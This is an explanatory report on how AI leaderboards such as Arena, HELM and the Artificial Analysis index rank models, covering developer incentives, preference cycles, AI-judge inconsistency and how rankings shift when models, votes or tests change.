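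A rule that resists one kind of manipulation may be open to others. Mean win rate depends on which models are in the pool, which is one reason HELM dropped it when it created a newer leaderboard in 2025. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) sets out conditions under which a developer gains by entering another copy of a competitive model in an arena.

### Win rates and sameness

Besides encouraging cheating, a leaderboard may lead developers to build very similar models if they are all trying to win the same contest. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this using a market in which each model has a certain value to users on each task. Users tend to pick the better model but sometimes make mistakes, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two options. Each developer wants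 users to pick its model as often as possible.

An invented example with two tasks shows how this can lead to imitation. An existing model is worth 4 on coding and 0 on writing. A new developer can build a model worth a total of 5, split between the two tasks in any way.

| New model's value (coding, writing) | Average win rate | Total value to users | Weighted win rate, summed over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
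| 4.5, 0.5 | 62% | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 0, 5 | 51% | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The new developer gets the most wins by copying the existing model's strengths and being slightly better at both tasks. Users would get almost twice as much value from a model that specializes in writing. But a huge win counts no more than a narrow one, so the specialist's large margins on nearly every writing task don't make up for its losses on nearly every coding task.

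The last column uses the remedy that Donahue and Raghavan propose, a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being picked by the value of its answer, so the specialist now does better. They proved that this gives developers more reason to specialise and increases the value that users receive. A leaderboard could estimate an answer's value by asking voters to rate the winning answer from one to five stars. Star ratings would bring back the problem of inconsistent grading, which Arena avoids by asking for comparisons.

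Win rates sometimes reward specialisation over imitation. If the new developer in the example could produce a total value of only 3, it would win 38% of the time by copying the existing model's profile and 49% by specialising in writing. By these formulas, the strongest developers have the most reason to imitate, while weaker ones do better by specialising where existing models are weaker.

More choice can even leave users worse off. A user with a single model worth 4 on some task always gets 4. If a second model worth 2 appears and the user picks it by mistake 12% of the time, the average falls to about 3.8.

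Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by adding the cost of developing each skill. In their model, developer i receives

average over rivals j of Σ w(k) σ(θ(i, k) − θ(j, k)) − cost of i's investment

Here θ(i, k) is how good developer i's model is at skill k, w(k) is the weight of that skill in the evaluation, and σ turns a difference in ability into a chance of winning, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Developers differ in how well they turn investment into each skill.

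If all the developers have the same methods, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models, and similar methods lead to similar models if the equilibrium is stable enough. Developers with different strengths can end up building different models. In one example, one developer is four times as effective as its rival at the first skill, the rival has the same advantage at the second, and each invests only in the skill it is better at. But a shared evaluation can still lead developers with different methods to build similar models. In another example, one skill carries 65% of the weight, and two developers with very different methods produce models with almost exactly the same balance of skills.

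The game described by Raman and colleagues can reach an equilibrium when the one described by Chen and colleagues cannot, because its developers care about win rate rather than rank. A model that becomes slightly better than its rival gains a whole place in the ranking but only a slightly higher win rate. Raman and colleagues show that their equilibrium can disappear if the slightly better model almost always wins comparisons. A designer could therefore calm the competition by publicising win rates and margins of error more prominently than ranks, although customers and journalists might still focus on who is first.

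### Evidence from Arena and OpenRouter

Raman and colleagues then looked for these patterns in Arena's scores from March 2024 to September 2026, using eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each developer's best model, they removed the effects of its overall strength and of each category's average score, which left the developer's profile of relative strengths and weaknesses.

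On average, two developers' profiles were no more alike than if the researchers had shuffled the results at random. This is weaker evidence that developers differ than it seems, because subtracting each category's average removes whatever the developers have in common. The remaining profiles must roughly cancel out, so their average similarity has to be close to zero. If every developer had shifted its effort from writing to coding, this comparison would not show it.

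In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. Anthropic's models, for example, were consistently weaker in the English category than their overall strength would predict, and Cohere's were stronger in creative writing. Google's profile resembled Meta's, and OpenAI's resembled Anthropic's. Overall, these differences grew at first and then shrank, so developers have recently become less specialised, though they have kept some of their distinct strengths.

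Developers also improved most where they were behind. In 106 cases where one of 12 developers got a new top model, each additional 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement. Chance could explain some of this, because an unluckily low score for the old model makes both the gap and the later improvement look bigger. The researchers split 116,257 battles into random halves and estimated that noise alone would produce about 1 point of improvement per 10. The 4.8-point figure is already corrected for this.

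It is less clear whether competition drove the catching up. When the researchers separated the effect of a developer's own weakness from the effect of its rival's strength, they found no sign that a stronger rival led to a better new model. Developers may simply have been fixing their models' worst faults, which they might do without any leaderboard.

Meanwhile, the top of the ranking became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and its lead over the 50th fell by 66%. The arrival of more models may explain part of this, but the number of developers within 100 points of the top model also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level.

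Users have also spread out across developers. Raman and colleagues measured how widely traffic was divided on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. They used the effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as four, but if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as barely more than one. This number grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. That would be surprising if one model were best for everyone, but users could also be spreading out because of prices or because OpenRouter sometimes chooses the model for them.

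Raman and colleagues state that their data do not show that leaderboards caused any of these changes. The data do count against the simplest prediction that developers would become alike, since developers have become closer in overall strength but still differ somewhat in what they do well.

### When training for the test is progress

A developer accused of training for a test might reply that tests are meant to encourage such training. If a benchmark consists of useful programming problems and a model gets better at them, users get a better programming model. On this view, a leaderboard serves its purpose when it makes developers compete to achieve such improvements.

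The theories above cannot settle this, because their answers follow from their assumptions. Chen and colleagues model training for the test as raising the score without changing quality, so all of it is waste. In Raman and colleagues' model, investment produces real ability, and evaluators can direct that investment by giving more weight to the skills they want developers to improve.

The right assumption depends first on whether the improvement carries over to new problems. Gordienko and colleagues distinguish training on a benchmark's data from using knowledge of its tasks to choose other training material. Memorised answers are useless outside the test, but practice on similar problems may teach a skill. An evaluator can check by writing new questions of the same kind. If the model keeps its lead on them, the training probably taught it a skill.

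The test must also reward what users need. If users mostly want help with long documents, practice that really improves a model's answers to short exam questions is a poor use of effort, and no one can see the mistake from the scores alone. The developer's defence is much stronger when the tests cover a broad range of tasks and are weighted by how people use the models.

Even then, the defence applies to each model separately. In the two-task example, the imitator was better than the existing model at both coding and writing, so it was progress by any fair test. Users would still have been better off if its developer had built the writing specialist instead.

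## Whether models can be put in one order at all

If each model has one latent quality, cycles result from sampling error and should fade as votes accumulate. People who see a leaderboard as an election or a game expect some cycles to be real, and Nash averaging is designed largely to handle them. Data can help decide which view is right, but a cycle can have several causes.

### Where cycles come from

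When voters disagree, their majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of them rank three models A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. More votes would not change this. If every voter accidentally picks the wrong model in one battle out of five, each win shrinks from 67% to 60%, but the cycle remains. It also remains if the groups differ in size, as long as each has less than half the voters.

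A single judge can also produce a cycle by using different standards for different pairs. For example, a judge might pick the more accurate model if the accuracy scores differ by at least five points, and the better writer otherwise. Suppose model A scores 80 for accuracy, B 77 and C 74, while C writes best and A worst. The judge prefers B to A and C to B for their writing, but A to C for its accuracy.

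Cycles can arise even when everyone agrees on how good each answer is. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), model A's answers have a quality of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's have 1, 6 or 8, and C's have 3, 5 or 7. All three models average 5, and the better answer always wins. Yet A beats B in five of the nine possible match-ups, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five.

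Finally, a cycle may arise by chance alone. If three models are spaced 10 points apart on Arena's scale, the majorities form a cycle about 21% of the time with about 100 votes per pair, which is what Arena would have if it spread its votes evenly. The figure falls to about 5% with 1,000 votes per pair and to practically zero with 10,000.

### Ruling out luck

To test whether chance could explain the cycles, an analyst can fit Bradley-Terry scores to the real votes, then use those scores to simulate votes, with as many battles for each pair as in the real data. Bradley-Terry doesn't allow cycles in the underlying preferences, so any cycles in the simulated votes are due to chance. If the real data contain more cycles than nearly all of a thousand simulations, Bradley-Terry and chance together explain the real votes poorly. The analyst should then repeat the test with a more flexible statistical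 model that also rules out cycles, because the Bradley-Terry estimates of how close some pairs are may be wrong.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classic formula for counting the cycles. If all n models have met and model i beats s(i) of the others, the number of trios that form a cycle is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(i)(s(i) − 1)/2

In every trio without a cycle, one model beats both of the others, so the number of cyclic trios, T, is the total number of trios minus the number with such a winner. The coefficient of consistency, 1 − T/T(max), is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Among 20 models there are 1,140 trios, of which at most 330 can be cyclic. If coin flips decided every comparison, 285 trios would be cyclic on average, for a coefficient of about 0.14.

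The share of cyclic trios is more informative than whether a leaderboard has any cycle, because a cycle becomes more likely as models are added. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for randomly drawn preferences by dividing the candidates into separate trios. If three voters rank models at random, any given trio has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty models make ten separate trios, so the chance of a cycle is at least about 44%, and with 300 models it is over 99%.

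The strength of a cycle also matters. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits paired results into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. Suppose A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40 and C beats A 55–45, with the same number of votes for each pair. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.20. Under Bradley-Terry they would add up to zero, but they add up to 1.01, so the cyclic part of each result is a third of that, or 0.34. This equals 59 points on Arena's scale, while the scores put A only 12 points above B, and B 12 above C.

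### Tests on Arena's votes

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1.49 million Arena battles between 129 AI models. If Bradley-Terry is correct, the extra information they gave it should not improve its predictions. Ratings calculated from a separate half of the battles made no significant difference. But a term that allows for cycles made a significant difference (p = 0.001), as did each AI model's running Elo rating at the time of the battle (p < 10⁻¹⁰). The running ratings may have picked up changes over time rather than cycles.

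So Bradley-Terry does not fit the votes exactly, but with this many votes a test can detect departures too small to matter. Tang and colleagues tried to predict each vote from the earlier ones. Elo had an average log loss of 0.6607, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time gives 0.6931. A system that gives each model several numbers, and so can represent cycles, scored 0.6611, and a separate win rate for every pair scored 0.6619. Even when fitted to all the votes in hindsight, the system with several numbers did hardly any better than a single score per model.

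Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, identified one thing that Bradley-Terry gets wrong, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier k for related models:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s(i) − s(j))

| Relation between the two models | k, 2023–24 votes | k, 2025 votes | Ties, 2023–24 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 | 44% |
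| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 | 43% |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 1.17 | – |
| Unrelated | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) | 35% |

Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies share most of their quirks, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. The 2025 estimates come from a much smaller set of 135,634 votes and are less certain.

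This error does not create cycles. A positive multiplier can change the size of a win but can't turn it into a loss, so Bradley-Terry estimates can have the wrong odds but the right order. Correcting the error barely changed the leaderboard.

Bradley-Terry fit the results for unrelated models very well. Bakshi and colleagues compared each pair's direct results with those implied by its results against shared opponents. If Bradley-Terry is right, the slope relating the two should be 1, and it was 0.99. That is good evidence for a common order, though an average slope could hide cycles whose effects cancel out. The votes scattered more than Bradley-Terry allows, by a factor of 1.71 in the older data and 1.13 in the newer data, where 1 would mean no excess. But statistical models that can represent cycles predicted new votes almost no better, so cycles probably explain little of the excess.

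The two studies are not independent, since both use Arena records of 129 models from the same period. Those models vary widely in strength, while the leaders on Arena are now only a few points apart. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Boubdir and colleagues that found Elo ratings least reliable between models of similar strength.

### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

Cycles are easier to count when an AI model is the judge, because it can compare every pair of answers to the same prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The judges compared each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the verdicts.

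GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the models' strengths, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. This bias explains many of the cycles but not all, since GPT-4-Turbo produced some even on prompts where the order made no difference. Those cycles would be consistent with judging criteria that vary from pair to pair.

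Most of this disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they found no cycles in any of the 1,140 possible trios of 20 models. A few cycles appeared when they showed the judge each pair only once, in a random order. The results also departed from Bradley-Terry in milder ways. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

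Prompting the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but produced more cycles. Allowing ties made both problems worse, but giving the judge a checklist of criteria helped slightly.

Both of those judges are now old, but cycles still occur. Pokharel and colleagues had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models decide which homeless households should get help first and which emergency patients were most urgent. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. A judge that picked a new random order for each run would have no cycles within a run, so an absence of cycles is little evidence that a judge's rankings are good.

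### Tests and games

When tests are the voters, the evidence suggests a common order, at least at the top. In their study of benchmark rigging, Gordienko and colleagues found a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model in pairwise comparisons, on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Such a winner would be very unlikely if the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard had ranked its 4,507 models at random. Cycles are still possible, but only among the models below the winner.

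This is compatible with the cycles that Gordienko and colleagues found in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects in *Beyond Arrow*, because those cycles came from combining accuracy with speed and length, while the rigging study used only accuracy. Models that are good at one exam tend to be good at others, but they are not necessarily fast.

Games provide the clearest signs of cycles. Tang and colleagues found that the system with several numbers per player predicted better than Elo for Hearthstone (log loss of 0.6847 against 0.6898), a card game in which one type of deck can be strong against a second and weak against a third. The system also predicted better than Elo on simulated matches based on the win rates of 888 AI agents trained to play StarCraft. The extra numbers can capture other departures from Bradley-Terry too, so cycles may not explain all of the improvement.

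Elo predicted better than this system in several human games, including tennis and Scrabble, but the players there had too few matches for a complicated system to learn much. In Go and chess variants, where the records were denser, the system with several numbers predicted better than Elo. Arena's models had about 23,000 battles each, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain why the system failed to beat Elo there. The same comparison would be useful on Game Arena's records of language models playing chess.

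### Languages and tasks

Disagreement among voters could matter even if it rarely produces cycles. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that Arena's overall ranking hides groups with conflicting preferences. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties across 52 models and 116 languages, and fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings by language, language family and task.

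Rankings by language differed much more from the overall ranking than rankings by task did. The five leading models moved by 5 to 14 places on average between the overall ranking and the rankings for language families. Grok-4 fell from third overall to last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. The overall ranking gave the actual winner a sufficiently high chance in 21% of votes, while at least one ranking in a portfolio of five did so in over 96%.

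These figures make the disagreement look larger than the data can support. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, but it takes at least 51 comparisons to connect 52 models. With so few votes, a model that happens to win all its battles gets an extreme score. They also judged each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, so matching noise improved its result. Groups formed at random did have less extreme scores than the language groups, which is evidence of a real difference if the random groups were equally small.

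The portfolio's coverage is also less impressive than it sounds. A random order of the 52 models has an even chance of placing the winner of a given vote above the loser. With five random orders, at least one would do so for 31 votes out of 32 on average, or 97%.

They also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same pair. But the same share cancels in any pair that splits 64–36, the result that Bradley-Terry predicts for a 100-point lead. They put the chance of winning with a 50-point lead at 53% and call it nearly random, but on Arena's scale it is 57%.

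Rankings probably differ between languages, since a model that writes excellent English may write poor Hungarian. A better test would fit a ranking to half the votes in each language and check whether it predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does, much as Frick and colleagues tested prompt-specific scores. Language does not seem to explain the errors that Bakshi and colleagues found. When they used only English votes, the multipliers for related models fell slightly, from 1.37 to 1.33, from 1.26 to 1.17 and from 1.12 to 1.11.

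Different rankings for different languages would not necessarily produce cycles. If there are only two groups and everyone votes according to their group's order, the majority result for every pair of models matches the larger group's order.

### When a rule misses a clear order

Even when a leaderboard has no cycles, its voting rule can disagree with the majorities, so showing that there are no cycles does not justify the rule. In the five-voter example, the majorities rank the models A, B, C, but the Borda count and Bradley-Terry put B first.

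Tang and colleagues explain when this can happen by distinguishing weak from strong transitivity. Weak transitivity requires that each model wins at least half its battles against every model below it. Strong transitivity also requires the higher model to do at least as well as the lower one against every other opponent. If strong transitivity holds and all pairs meet equally often, Bradley-Terry recovers the true order with enough votes. The five voters' preferences are only weakly transitive, because A beats B but does worse against C, winning 3–2 where B wins 5–0.

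Even when strong transitivity holds, Bradley-Terry can rank players wrongly if the pairings are uneven. In another example from Tang and colleagues, player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but they never meet. Player 3 plays only the weakest player, number 5, and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 plays the champion, who nearly always wins, and player 4, whom it beats 70% of the time. Player 4 is about even with player 5. Bradley-Terry therefore rates player 2 only a little above player 5 and far below player 3. With 10,000 simulated games, the confidence intervals for players 2 and 3 did not overlap, so the wrong ranking looked certain.

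### The data that would settle the question

A leaderboard could find out how common real cycles are by concentrating its votes on fewer models. Estimating one pair's win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 decisive votes. Twenty models make 190 pairs, which would take about 456,000 decisive votes, or roughly 700,000 battles if 35% end in ties. Arena's chat ranking already uses more than nine million votes. The models would have to stay fixed and the battles would have to take place within a short period, so that changes in the models or the voters do not look like cycles.

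That would show whether cycles exist but not why. To find the cause, the site could show the same person three answers to one prompt, two at a time, and repeat some comparisons later to measure how often people contradict themselves by accident. If each person ranks the answers consistently but the majority preferences form a cycle, the cycle comes from disagreement between voters. If individuals keep producing the same cycles, they are using different standards for different pairs. If neither happens for any single prompt but the models still form a cycle overall, the cycle comes from how the quality of each model's answers varies, as in the example where all three models average 5.

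Arena's public data are not enough for this three-answer comparison. The 2025 votes that Moondra and colleagues used do not identify the voters. The 2023–24 records distinguish between voters, so Bakshi and colleagues could resample the votes by voter, but each battle compares only two answers to a prompt. Arena would probably need to run the three-answer comparison as a separate experiment.

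## How much a ranking depends on which models, votes and tests are included

Even if real cycles are rare, a leaderboard's order can change when its operator adds a model, loses some votes or replaces a test. Researchers have used real data to measure the effects of adding models and changing votes. The best evidence on replacing tests comes from an index that changed most of its tests during 2026.

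### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tests and three models. Four tests rank the models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A and B tie with 10 Borda points each, and C has 7. A fourth model, D, is then added, and it ranks between B and C on the first seven tests and last on the other two. B gains nine points for beating D on every test and A gains only six, so B now leads A by 19 to 16, although the order of A and B is unchanged on every test.

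Such reversals require tests that disagree, so Zhang and Hardt measure how much they do. They add up the ranks that each model receives over n tests. If Σ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then for m models

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

Diversity is 0 when all the tests give the same ranking and 1 when every model has the same rank total across the tests. In the example, the totals before D is added are 17, 17 and 20, so Σ is 6 and diversity is 0.96.

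They also measured sensitivity, which is how much the overall ranking can change while each test still ranks the models in the same order. For leaderboards that use mean win rate, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of lower-ranked models that would reorder them most when added. Adding models doesn't change the other models' average scores, so for leaderboards that use a plain average, they replaced part of each test's answer key with random labels. This moves every model's score towards chance and shrinks the gaps between models, which effectively lowers the test's weight. The search could reduce a weight to about 1% of its original value.

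More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that swapped places was 0.96 across seven benchmarks that use averages and 0.61 across eleven that use win rates. The search reversed 54% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six varied tests and a diversity of 0.82, but 12% on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tests with a diversity of 0.13.

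Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because if all the tests rank the models the same way, changing their weights can't change the order. The figures are also worst cases, found by a search that could cut a test's weight a hundredfold, which few people would call an irrelevant change. A milder and more informative version of the search let no test lose more than half its weight. It still reversed 13% of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one of the 100 models by about 45 places.

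The shifts in the win-rate rankings are smaller than they look. On more than half of those benchmarks, some model moved at least half the maximum distance, but seven of the eleven benchmarks come from HEIM, a suite for image generators that covered 26 models. The top fifth of 26 is about five models, so half the maximum distance is only two places.

### HELM's change of rule

Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, ranked models by mean score on the leaderboard it created in 2025, partly because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are included. Readers can interpret a mean score without knowing what those other models are. CRFM also reports mean scores on a later leaderboard for Arabic.

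The change has a drawback, because mean win rate is harder to rig by training on the tests, as Gordienko and colleagues found. Any developer could train on public tests, but a developer could not easily have filled HELM's pool with helpful competitors, because Stanford's researchers decided which models to run. If manipulation were the only concern, the old rule would have been better for HELM. The new rule gives a more stable ranking, but the experiment with random labels shows that an average is sensitive to how widely scores are spread on each test.

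An operator could get much of both benefits by calculating every model's win rate against a fixed panel of reference models. Adding new models would not change the order of the older ones, and a huge gain on one test would count for no more than beating every panel model on that test. The operator would need to replace the panel as models improved, because models that beat the whole panel on every test would tie at 100%. HELM is unlikely to try this because the project has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

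### Removing and adding models on an arena

Fleisig and colleagues tested how the choice of models affects the ranking, using about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and refitted the scores. This moved a remaining model by one to four places relative to the others, depending on the family removed. Removing the Claude family had the largest effect, probably because its strongest model had appeared in 14,000 battles, more than any other model.

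Removing a model family also removes votes, which makes every estimate noisier. Fleisig and colleagues therefore compared this with removing the same number of battles at random, and found that the loss of votes explained part of the movement. But some models gained more from the presence of the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families than random removal could explain.

They also removed one model at a time, and found that 38% of models moved further than in the random trials. That figure may be too high. With only five random trials per comparison, removing a model could produce the largest movement by chance up to one time in six, and this could happen with any of the 54 other models.

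Some of the family effects have a plausible cause. One version of Gemma 2 ranked two places higher when other Gemma models were included. Bakshi and colleagues had found that a stronger model beats its close relatives by more than their scores predict, so including those relatives should help the best member of a family.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found larger shifts in a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. When they removed the most influential model, 28 others changed rank, one by ten places. But removing that model also removed 6.2% of the votes, and the most influential models tend to connect many others through shared opponents. Arena avoids this loss of information by keeping the battles of retired models.

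Fleisig and colleagues also tried adding models. For each target model, they looked for a third model whose copies would raise the target's rank most, then added up to ten copies along with the third model's battles. The best third model is one that the target beats more often than the target's close competitors do. One target rose from 19th place to 4th, but most rose between one and seven places, and the average gain was 2.74. Models just below a tight cluster of competitors were the easiest to move up, because a small change in score put them ahead of several models at once.

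The experiment probably overstates what real copies would do. The 100,000 votes were spread over 1,485 pairs of models, or about 67 per pair, so luck could affect a pair's results. Each copy repeated any luck the target had against the third model, whereas a real copy would have new battles. The copies also added a lot of data. Ten copies of an average model, with about 3,600 battles each, would add about 36,000 battles, over a third of the original total. A developer would also find it harder to get ten copies of someone else's model listed than to enter variants of its own.

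### Giving less weight to lower-ranked models

As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues adapted the Dowdall rule, which gives 1/r points for place r on a ballot. They cite research on two Pacific island states. In Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections, politicians have gained by nominating extra candidates. This tactic seems far less effective in Nauru, which uses the Dowdall rule.

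Arena voters do not submit full rankings, so the researchers first order the models by how many others each one beats head-to-head. A win by the model in place r then counts as

w(r) = (1 − β) + β/r

votes. When β is 0, every win counts equally, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. When β is 1, a win by the tenth model counts only a tenth as much as a win by the first. The table shows how much adding copies could still help at different settings. The last column gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

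| β | Largest gain, in places | Average gain, in places | Agreement with the ordinary ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average. A setting of 0.5 seems at least as good, because it lowers the average and stays closer to the ordinary ranking, though it cuts the largest gain only to 10.

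Either setting distorts the scores. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, the weighting adds log w(r) to each model's score. With β at 0.75, the second model's weight is 0.625, which puts it an extra 82 points behind the first on Arena's scale. Two equally good models could end up 82 points apart just because one came first in the preliminary order. The gaps between scores would also no longer predict win rates. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest preventing anyone from submitting many similar models at once, which would avoid this distortion.

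### A handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Arena data in which one version of GPT-4 narrowly led another. Deleting two votes, 0.003% of the total, reversed their order. In both of those votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model. One prompt asked how to package Python classes, and the other asked for C++ projects that a student could put on a CV.

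Trying every possible pair of votes would have meant refitting the scores more than a billion times. The researchers instead estimated each vote's influence from a single fit:

change in the scores if vote n is removed ≈ H⁻¹ g(n)

Here g(n) is the slope of the vote's penalty, which is the amount the vote adds to the negative log-likelihood, and H is the curvature of the total penalty. The size of g(n) depends on the difference between the result and the prediction, as in an Elo update, so upsets matter most. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, g(n) is 19 times as large for a loss as for a win. The software finds the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, deletes them and refits the scores to check the result.

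Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversing and adding votes. They applied it to several arenas, basketball results and MT-Bench, a set of expert judgements of chatbot answers. The table shows how many changes they needed to replace the leader. They stopped searching at 5% of the data.

| Data | Votes or games | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
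| Chatbot Arena with AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | None found |
| NBA basketball, top 50 | 109,892 | 24 | 15 | 55 |

The method picks votes one at a time by estimated influence, so even smaller sets may exist. Randomly chosen changes had almost no effect on the overall ranking.

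These numbers are small mainly because the leads are small. A model that wins 52% of its battles falls to a tie if 2% of the results are reversed. In Arena's November table, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points, a predicted win rate of 50.6%. Reversing 0.6% of Carbon's 4,273 votes, or about 25, would erase that lead. The order of the two was already undecided within Arena's margins of error, so this test adds little to what the rank spreads show. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts curated it, but a larger gap between its top two models would have the same effect.

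They also ran a stricter test, counting the vote changes needed to put the lower of two neighbouring models on each leaderboard ahead with no overlap between the confidence intervals. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as merely swapping the two. Even so, reversing 12 votes was enough for the models in 22nd and 23rd place in the Chatbot Arena data. On WebDev Arena, it took 23 reversals or 342 removals for the models in 12th and 13th place. The usual intervals assume that the votes are a fair sample, so a few carefully selected votes can make a false lead look statistically certain.

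### Replacing the tests

In an index that combines several benchmarks, the tests act as voters, and the company that runs the index can replace most of them within months. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives an example. Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, released in June 2026, used nine tests. Only AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination, was still in version 5.0 in October, in a new edition. The company had dropped the others or replaced them, in some cases with harder versions of the same test.

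Many of these changes had good reasons. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models. The company also wanted more tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train on. It announced on 4 September that version 4.2 doubled these tests' share of the index's weight to 40%. Version 4.3 raised it to 45%.

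Those two versions, which appeared three days apart, give the clearest evidence of how such changes affect the ranking. On version 4.2, Claude Fable 5.1 led and GPT-6 Astra was second. Artificial Analysis reported that they tied at 53 points on version 4.3. The company had only replaced two tests, which together carried 15% of the weight, and changed how one test handled images. On the new edition of Terminal-Bench, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 52.0%, a difference worth 0.7 points on the index at the test's 10% weight. Fable still scored higher on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and on SciCode.

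Scores published at different times show some complete reversals in rank. Aigazine listed Gemini 3 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on version 3.0, but The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reported the opposite order on version 4.0. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) gives scores from 7 June, just before version 4.1. The August scores come from the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026).

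| Change of version | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 70 and 73 | 49 and 48 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 51.5 and 53.8 | 44 and 42 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 52 and 53 | 38 and 36 |

All three reversals were between models within about three points of each other, and other pairs kept their order. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was just ahead of GPT-5.5 before and after version 4.1. The second reversal is the least certain, because MEO Advisors does not give the reasoning-effort setting for DeepSeek's model.

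Changes in grading can also change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that graded three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the gaps that reversed. Better grading and more questions would measure performance on the chosen tests more precisely, but they could not determine whether an index should include customer service at a bank, which version 4.3 dropped, or business software, which it added.

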